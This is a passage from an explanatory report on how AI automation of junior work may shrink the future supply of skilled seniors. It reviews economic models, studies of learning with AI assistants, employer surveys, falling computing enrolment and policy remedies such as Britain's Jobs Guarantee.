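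The calculation also treats 3% fewer junior staff as 3% fewer beginners across the economy. But the 3% is probably a difference from comparable affiliates, so the adopters may have more juniors than before, which would increase the supply of future seniors. Beginners that multinationals don't hire may also train at other firms.

Small changes in careers would close the gap. Firms would need 10% more seniors than the 97 available. They would have them if people retired three years later and so spent 33 years as seniors instead of 30. Promoting people after seven years instead of ten would have the same effect, provided they learned enough in that time. Keeping more juniors in the profession would also work. If half of them now become seniors, that share would have to rise to 55%. The United States already shows small signs of such changes. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that juniors at adopting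 firms there had become less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

Shortages in particular occupations could be worse than the average, though. Raymond and Dillon estimate that hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. If that lasted and nothing else changed, the number of senior engineers would eventually fall by 40% too, and it would not come close to making up the loss if engineers retired three years later.

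### When automation saves too little

Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) show in *Immiserizing Automation* why a shortage of senior workers may not correct itself, even though higher pay for them ought to attract more beginners. The three economists work at the research centre CREI and Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. "Immiserizing" means that a technical improvement leaves the economy poorer.

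In the model, people work for two periods, once when young and once when old. They can climb a career ladder, where junior work when young qualifies them for senior work when old, or take an ordinary job that needs no experience and pays the same at every age. Everyone can borrow and save freely, and firms compete until they make no profit.

For example, the ladder might pay someone $30,000 a year when young and $60,000 when old, while the ordinary job pays $40,000 throughout. If money in the second half of a career counts for half as much, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 3.5% over 20 years, the two are equally attractive at the start, because the ladder is worth 30,000 + 30,000 and the ordinary job 40,000 + 20,000. But the ladder pays $5,000 a year more on average, and because firms make no profit, the person also produces $5,000 a year more there.

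If a machine can do junior work for slightly less than a junior costs, junior pay has to fall to match it, say to $28,000. Cheaper junior work makes each senior more valuable, so firms bid senior pay up to about $62,000. Average pay on the ladder hasn't changed, but more of it arrives late, so the ladder is worth only about $59,000 to someone starting out. The undecided person therefore takes the ordinary job and produces less. The machine's savings are too small to make up for this loss, so long-run output falls.

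The table applies the model's wage formulas to this person, assuming senior work accounts for two thirds of the value of production and the interest rate stays the same.

| Saving on junior work | Junior pay | Senior pay | Average pay | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 |
| 7% | $28,000 | $62,000 | $45,000 | $59,000 |
| 50% | $15,000 | $85,000 | $50,000 | $57,000 |
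| 75% | $7,500 | $120,000 | $64,000 | $67,500 |
| (Ordinary job) | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

With a 50% saving, people still leave the career ladder, but those who stay produce more, so total output may rise or fall. With a 75% saving, senior pay is high enough to attract people to the ladder again. Asriyan and colleagues prove that large enough savings always raise output. Higher senior pay therefore draws in beginners only if automation saves enough to outweigh the lower pay at the start. In practice, a junior earning $7,500 would also need a lender willing to wait 20 years for repayment.

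Some people might skip junior jobs and start in senior ones, where they would be less productive than experienced workers. Asriyan and colleagues find that this can make the loss worse, because more people choose to start as poorly prepared seniors as junior pay falls.

When the machine is introduced, output rises at first, because the economy still has all the senior workers it trained earlier and they now have cheaper help. Output falls below its old level only when those workers retire and a smaller group replaces them. Chandar and Klein Teeselink tentatively report modest productivity gains, but these would look much the same whether or not a loss followed.

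Preventing the loss would hurt some workers. People who are already senior when the machine arrives get the extra $2,000 a year without ever having earned the lower junior wage. If the government banned the machine, later generations of workers would be better off, but today's seniors would lose their raise. The model assumes that markets work perfectly, so any policy that prevents the loss makes somebody worse off. The three economists acknowledge that if firms also avoid training because rivals can hire their trainees, there may be policies that help some people without hurting others.

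### What happened with robots

The evidence for the model comes from industrial robots, not AI. Asriyan and colleagues used US Census and related survey data from 1970 to 2020 to compare industries where robots could mainly do younger workers' tasks with industries where older workers' tasks were equally or more exposed. They adjusted for each industry's total exposure to robots. After 1980, employment fell by about a further 10% for each standard deviation increase in the bias of robot exposure towards younger workers' tasks. The average age of the workforce also rose, and pay increased more steeply over a career.

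All three results fit the model, but they don't show that robots made the United States poorer, because a worker who leaves one industry may do equally well in another. Industries that gave their youngest workers the most repetitive tasks may also have declined for other reasons, such as foreign competition.

Asriyan and colleagues also used a version of the model to estimate the effect on the whole economy, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Robots could do about 21% of junior tasks and 6% of senior tasks. With savings of 30% on those tasks, as earlier research suggests, output rose by 2.6%. That is about a quarter less than the rise of roughly 3.5% that would have occurred if people had chosen careers by average lifetime pay.

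It is unclear whether generative AI's cost savings fall within the range in which the model predicts a loss. *Payrolls to Prompts* found that AI cost firms 20 to 25 times less than the labour it replaced, a saving of at least 95%, which is far beyond that range. But that comparison may leave out the time seniors spend checking the output. The model's prediction also depends on what happens to junior pay, which seems to have fallen in Britain but hardly at all in the American and Danish data.

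### Where beginners learn

The supply of expertise could suffer even if the number of junior jobs stayed the same. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which beginners learn whatever the expert they work for knows, including judgement that nobody can write down. The best experts take on several beginners each, so their methods spread.

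Suppose a leading surgeon's practice trains ten people at a time. If AI does enough of the routine work, the practice may need only six. The other four train with less skilled surgeons, who can now afford to hire them. Junior employment hasn't changed, but the next generation has six people with the best training instead of ten, and the other four will later teach weaker methods to their own trainees. Output rises at first because AI does the routine work more cheaply, but later grows more slowly.

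The four would pay to stay, since the training will raise their income for life. They can't, because they have little money and their wage can't go below zero. They can offer only routine work, which AI has just made less valuable.

Ide also describes how the opposite could happen. If AI saves the leading surgeon so much supervision time that the practice can double in size, it will need 12 trainees even though each operation requires fewer of them, so more people will learn from the best. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but this evidence is thin. Studies have found fewer juniors in exposed occupations but haven't tracked where the missing juniors went, and only anecdotal reports suggest that graduates are moving to smaller, less prestigious firms.

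Multinationals may be unusually good places to learn, which affects how to interpret the 41-country study. If they are, a 3% loss of junior jobs there would do more damage than the same loss elsewhere, and a small rise could likewise do more good. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual beginners from employer to employer.

### Do people learn while AI helps them?

Beginners who do get jobs now often work with AI. If they learn less that way, a firm could keep all its juniors and still end up with weak seniors. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this risk with 52 programmers. Nearly all had at least four years' experience, but none had used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once.

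A random half of the programmers had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. All of them had written instructions and web search. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could, and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly wider gap.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for supervising AI. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, against one for the AI group, and probably learned from fixing them. The AI group was not reliably faster, averaging about 23 minutes against 25.

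The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant, which Shen and Tamkin worked out by watching screen recordings.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
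| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the programmers who had no AI. But they chose their own approach, so they may already have been more curious or more able. Groups of two or three people are also too small to prove much. The comparison between the two randomly assigned halves is much stronger evidence.

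The experiment covered about an hour's work with one tool, and a quiz taken right after it can't show what people would remember a year later. The participants also had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. But newer tools can complete whole tasks with little input, and Shen and Tamkin expect these to reduce learning further. Employers may also find it hard to make juniors practise without AI. In an early pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings.

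Evidence from customer support is more encouraging. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company, which introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and experienced resolved about 30% more, while the most experienced gained little.

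New agents also improved faster with AI. All began at about 1.8 resolved problems an hour. Those without AI took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start took two months and passed 3 after five months.

This could mean that the agents had learned more, or only that they were copying good suggestions. The three economists tried to find out which by looking at periods when the assistant broke down. During these breakdowns, agents who had been using it still finished chats about 15 to 25% faster than before they got it. The benefit was small after one month of use and larger after three, as you would expect if they were learning. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning showed this benefit.

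The size of this effect is doubtful. The assistant shortened chats by only about 10 to 15% when it was working, and it would be strange if past use helped agents more than current use. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the chats during them may have been easier. Shorter chats also aren't necessarily better. But chats didn't get longer during breakdowns, as they should have if AI had left agents unable to cope alone.

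*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI materials in a university course, offers an explanation for such conflicting results. AI tends to help weaker users when it supplies expertise they lack or works on tasks it does reliably well. The support assistant had learned from the company's best agents, so beginners who followed it copied good practice. People learn less when they can get answers without working through the problem, as happened to students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 in a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues.

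AI can teach well if its designers make the learner do the thinking. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI tutor made students complete the reasoning themselves, and they learned more in less time than students in an active-learning classroom. The assistants that firms buy are usually meant to finish the work. The same paper warns of "never-skilling", a term from medical education for what happens when trainees rely on AI from the beginning and never acquire the skill.

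Evidence over longer periods is scarce. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. This link did not appear among those who had reached two elite contests that prohibit AI. Having to perform without AI may have made them practise properly, or people who practise properly may be more likely to reach those contests.

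*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that AI often improves people's immediate results but leaves their later ability to work without it unchanged or lower, depending heavily on how the tool is designed. It finds no proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure learning only in small groups, and the records of AI use that cover millions of people show only the work they produced.

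If the gains in customer support carried over to other jobs, firms could promote people sooner and need fewer beginners to produce the same number of senior workers. But support agents reach full productivity within a year, and nobody has shown that AI can take years off the training of an engineer or a lawyer. Beginners also have to be hired before they can benefit, and Raymond and Dillon point out that firms with Copilot cut entry-level hiring even though novices gain the most from AI in experiments.

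### If AI does senior work too

The pipeline argument depends on firms still needing human experts in 20 or 30 years. If AI takes over senior work as well, the smaller supply of senior workers may be enough to meet demand. The 9% shortfall in the earlier calculation would disappear if demand for senior workers fell by 3% instead of rising by 6.7%.

This hasn't happened so far. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) examined AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It estimated each US company's exposure from how closely its share price moved with the use of agents across the economy, then tracked job advertisements for six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of Anthropic's coding agent. Advertisements grew 4.73% less for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs,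 with no significant effect on senior ones.

Six months is short compared with a career, and AI that can do only junior work today may do much more by the time today's beginners are ready for promotion. Garicano describes a "supervision threshold", the skill level above which people can direct AI and below which they compete with it. If the threshold rises faster than people learn, they may never get above it, even with years of training.

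In the CREI model, automating senior work has the opposite effect to automating junior work. It raises junior pay relative to senior pay, which attracts more people to the career. But the model assumes that firms still need people to do the junior work, and if AI does that work too, there is little reason to expect more beginners.

Firms have to decide whom to train before they know how good AI will become. If they stop training because they expect AI to replace senior workers, and it doesn't, they will need a decade or more to make up for the people they didn't hire. If they keep training and AI does replace senior workers, they will have paid for skills they can't use, and the people they trained will have spent years preparing for jobs that no longer exist.

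## How are employers, students and governments responding to weaker junior hiring?

Many employers say they have cut junior jobs or plan to, but surveys disagree about how often AI is the reason. Students in the United States are turning away from computing courses. The British government is paying for temporary jobs for young people who have been out of work for a long time, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) mostly recommends training. There is very little evidence yet on whether these remedies work.

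### What employers have done

In May 2026 the polling company Survation surveyed 1,001 senior business leaders in the UK for the Work Foundation, a think tank at Lancaster University. According to the foundation's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis*, 36% had reduced the number of entry-level jobs for people aged 16 to 24 in the past year, and 43% had invested in AI or automation that reduced such roles.

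These two figures are hard to reconcile, because at least 7% of the employers must have said that technology had reduced entry-level roles but not that they had cut entry-level jobs. Some may have created other junior jobs instead, as a supermarket might if it installs self-service tills and hires people to pack online orders. Others may have agreed with a statement because it sounded plausible. Either way, 43% overestimates the share of employers that have fewer junior jobs because of AI.

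The Open University, which sells courses to employers, found a much lower figure in its 2026 survey. Learning News reports that 19% of employers had reduced early-career recruitment, and that 42% of those, or about 8% of all employers surveyed, named AI and automation as a factor.

In the Survation poll, 46% of large employers had cut entry-level jobs, compared with 24% of small ones. Large employers have more posts, so they are more likely to have cut at least one. A company with 5,000 staff that drops two traineeships counts the same in the poll as one that closes its whole graduate scheme. The poll therefore does not necessarily contradict the Danish central bank's result, in which only small adopters fell behind.

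Figures for British graduates also depend on what is counted. The job site Adzuna found that graduate vacancies fell 45% in a year, to their lowest level since 2016. IBTimes UK's *Graduate Job Vacancies Plunge to 8,383, Reaching a Ten-Year Low* (2026) gives cost control, not AI, as the main reason. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), an association of organisations that recruit students, replied that many graduates find work through advertisements not labelled "graduate", but did not dispute that the fall was worrying (ISE, 2026). In October, ISE (2026) reported that graduate jobs had stabilised, although employers were receiving 141 applications for each one.

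According to Imperial College London's *The graduate labour market in Spring 2026* (2026), the Bank of England's business contacts said in March that some large professional services firms wanted fewer graduates because of cost pressures and because AI had left less routine work for beginners.

Employers have also cut internships and placements, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises* (2026). These cuts make it harder to qualify for the remaining junior jobs. In the Survation poll, 62% of employers prioritised previous work experience when filling entry-level posts.

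The consultancy KPMG found that British and American advertisements for jobs requiring AI skills rose by 57% between January 2024 and January 2026. Among these, entry-level advertisements fell by 12%, while those for executives grew almost sixfold. These figures don't cover other jobs, so they don't show what happened to junior hiring in general. But they strengthen the earlier concern that the 41-country study, which identifies AI adopters from job advertisements, may pick out firms that were recruiting senior staff anyway.

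### What employers say they will do

Surveys by consultancies and by companies that sell services to employers find the most widespread plans to cut. Gizmodo's *The Young Are Being Battered by AI* reported on a survey of chief executives around the world by Oliver Wyman, a consultancy. Quartz covered a survey released by Deel, which sells payroll and human resources software. *Gen Z's hiring hell is real* (Fore, 2026) described one by the Graduate Management Admission Council, which runs an entrance exam for business schools. ThePrint reported a poll by the consultancy Accenture.

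Associations of employers that recruit students get calmer answers. ISE's *Entry-level work reshaped not replaced* (2026) gives the British results, and *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026), from the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), gives the American ones.

| Survey by | Respondents | Answer about junior jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Wyman | Chief executives worldwide | 43% plan to reduce junior roles within one or two years, up from 17% a year earlier |
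| Deel | Leaders in several countries, September 2025 | Two thirds expect to slow entry-level hiring |
| GMAC | 600 recruiters | One in three are replacing entry-level roles with AI |
| Accenture | UK business leaders | 40% expect AI to reduce entry-level roles |
| ISE | 144 UK employers, early 2026 | 40% expect AI to replace no entry-level roles within three years, 18% expect it to replace more than a tenth |
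| NACE | 183 US employers, autumn 2025 | 61% will not replace entry-level jobs with AI, and none has plans to within five years |

Sponsors' interests may explain part of the difference. A consultancy can sell advice on reorganising around AI, while the associations' members are employers that have chosen to recruit students. The questions' wording matters at least as much. A chief executive who plans to cut one junior post in 200 can truthfully say that the company will reduce junior roles. ISE asked how many roles AI would replace, and 42% of its respondents expected between 1% and 10%. If that group averages 5% and the 18% who expect more average 20%, the average employer would lose about 6% of its entry-level roles in three years.

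Many of the chief executives are also planning cuts before they know what AI can do. Two thirds told Oliver Wyman that their use of AI was still at the planning or pilot stage, and only 27% said the returns had met or exceeded expectations, down from 38% a year earlier. The few whose companies were seeing returns were more likely to be shifting their hiring towards juniors, although most still preferred mid-level staff. The group is small, but its answers suggest that some employers may reverse their cuts as they gain experience with AI.

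Employers know that cutting junior jobs could leave them short of experienced staff. In Deel's survey, 71% expected it to become harder to train and recruit future leaders because beginners would have fewer ways to learn. Two thirds expected to slow entry-level hiring, so more than a third must have expected both. That would make sense if each employer hoped to recruit experienced people whom others had trained.

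Some employers are expanding their intake for the same reason. NACE's *Hiring Outlook* reports that 25% of respondents planned to hire more graduates than the year before, 60% about as many and 15% fewer. Among those hiring more, 73% gave succession planning or their supply of future talent as a main reason, and 68% cited company growth. These figures describe plans, and fewer than a quarter of eligible NACE members responded. Employers that weren't recruiting graduates may have been less likely to reply.

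### Students are leaving computing

In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science was 12.4% lower than a year earlier at American four-year colleges and 12.3% lower at two-year colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Graduate enrolment in the subject fell by 10.4%. The Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from colleges, will publish final figures in January.

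Enrolment includes students in every year of a course, so a 12.4% fall in a single year is large. If all four years of a degree had started out the same size and only the number of new students had changed, that number would have had to fall by about half. The actual drop in new students is probably smaller, because some existing students will have switched subjects and the class that graduated in 2026 may have been unusually big.

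Students don't seem to be giving up on college. Total enrolment rose by 0.2%, and by 6.2% in health subjects at four-year colleges. One would expect students worried about AI to move from computing to health, since many health jobs involve physical care that software can't provide. There is some direct evidence of this worry in a survey of 710 people at the start of their careers, described in Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026). The survey found that students were increasingly changing their plans for fear of AI.

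But the Clearinghouse gives no cause for the decline in computing. Technology companies were already hiring less because of higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom, and a student who can't find an internship may choose another subject whatever the reason for the shortage.

Graduate courses also face problems unrelated to AI. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions affordability and limits on federal graduate loans, as well as uncertainty about AI. Quinn's *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (2026) reports that the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health fell by about 10% from 2024 to 2025. That figure is similar to the one for computing but counts only new students. Total graduate enrollment in those fields fell by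 less than 3%, so computing has probably lost students much faster than other sciences. Limits on graduate loans also can't explain the fall among undergraduates.

Smaller classes should eventually reduce competition for junior computing jobs. However, most students who started a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030, when the market for junior programmers may be very different.

### The IMF's warning

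Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, warned in Bangkok on 12 October 2026 that young people entering the labour market were the ones to worry about "first and foremost". She said they usually start in routine jobs and work their way up, and without those jobs they might end up as baristas (Fore, 2026, *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming*). She had also used the tsunami image in January, when she said AI was "like a tsunami hitting the labor market" (Fortune, 2026).

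Georgieva (2026) is more cautious in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, an article published three days after her Bangkok speech. She writes that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market", though she expects the nature of work to change faster. She also cites IMF research that found employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations fell by about 10% in Asia and the Pacific. Both statements can be true if demand rose in other occupations, or if employers advertised fewer jobs but kept the staff they had.

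On 16 October Georgieva called AI's net effect on jobs positive, but said many of the new jobs would be in services that "don't pay a lot" (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). Her concern is therefore more about which jobs young people will get than about how many jobs there will be.

Georgieva's article recommends teaching people to use AI, maintaining unemployment insurance and paying for retraining. It also calls for tax systems that neither favour nor penalise automation too heavily, and for labour markets flexible enough for firms to recruit the people they need. KPMG's analysis gives reason to doubt that teaching AI skills would remedy weak junior hiring. In the UK, employers filled entry-level jobs requiring AI skills in 30 days on average, compared with 51 days for managers and 63 for executives, so beginners with these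 skills are already easy to find. Training may help one graduate beat another to a job, but it won't create many new junior posts unless it makes beginners useful enough for firms to want more of them.

### Matching remedies to causes

Firms may hire fewer beginners because training costs too much, because rivals poach the people they train, because they are unsure what AI will soon be able to do, or because AI now does the tasks beginners used to do. The main remedies address different causes.

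| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence so far | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully subsidised temporary jobs | Cost of training and, briefly, uncertainty | A favourable estimate of cost per job, no results yet | Taxpayers |
| Lower payroll tax for under-25s | Cost of employing beginners | An estimate that it costs more per job | Taxpayers |
| Apprenticeship levy | Poaching and cost of training | More apprentices but fewer graduate recruits | Large employers |
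| Teaching AI skills | Beginners' lack of useful skills | Employers already fill such junior posts quickly | Governments, colleges and students |
| Redesigning junior jobs | Lack of tasks suited to beginners | No results on hiring yet | Employers |

Britain's Jobs Guarantee is the most concrete government measure. From autumn 2026, it offers a six-month job to people aged 18 to 24 who have been looking for work for 18 months while claiming Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. The government pays the full wage for 25 hours a week. It expects to support just over 90,000 people over three years. More than a million people aged 16 to 24 are outside work, education and training.

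The scheme will do little for the career ladders in law, accounting or software. A graduate who takes a café job after failing to find work as a programmer won't qualify. Six months is also short compared with professional training. The trainee accountant in the earlier example cost the firm $120,000 more over three years than the trainee's work was worth. Even if the government paid the trainee's full-time salary for six months, it would cover only $30,000 of that. The subsidy could still let an employer find out what a beginner can do alongside AI before committing to a permanent post.

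The Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby group, wants the government to change the threshold for National Insurance, a payroll tax, for workers under 25. The Work Foundation's *First steps* cites an estimate by the Resolution Foundation, another think tank, that this could cost 3.5 times as much per job as the Jobs Guarantee and a related Youth Jobs Grant, probably because firms would also get the tax cut for young people they already employ. But employers may have created some of the jobs subsidised by the two schemes anyway. If that is true of half of them, each additional job costs twice as much as it appears to, so the Work Foundation wants the government to fund only jobs that would not otherwise exist.

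Poaching needs a different remedy, because a subsidy for hiring a beginner doesn't stop a rival from recruiting the same person later. Britain's apprenticeship levy partly addresses this. Large employers pay it whether or not they train anyone and can recover the money by spending it on apprenticeships, so they save less by leaving the training to other firms. Poaching is also the kind of problem where the economists at CREI thought policy might help some people without hurting others.

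The levy may have changed whom employers train more than how many people they train. Wonkhe, a British higher education website, reported in 2025 that employers had hired 8% more school and college leavers, and linked the increase to large employers that pay the levy. But graduate hiring fell, and because graduates outnumbered apprentices, total entry-level hiring dropped by 5%. It might have dropped further without the levy, though these figures can't show that.

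Only redesigning junior jobs deals directly with the loss of beginners' tasks. KPMG suggests turning these jobs into apprenticeships in directing AI and judging its output. The World Economic Forum, working with PwC, has published a framework that covers job design, education and the supply of future talent. Employers have made little progress with redesign. In ISE's survey, 43% said that AI had already changed their entry-level roles but that they had not formally redesigned them. Firms that redesign these roles lose some of the time AI saves, because beginners learning to check a contract or a program need to work through it, and an experienced colleague needs to review the result.
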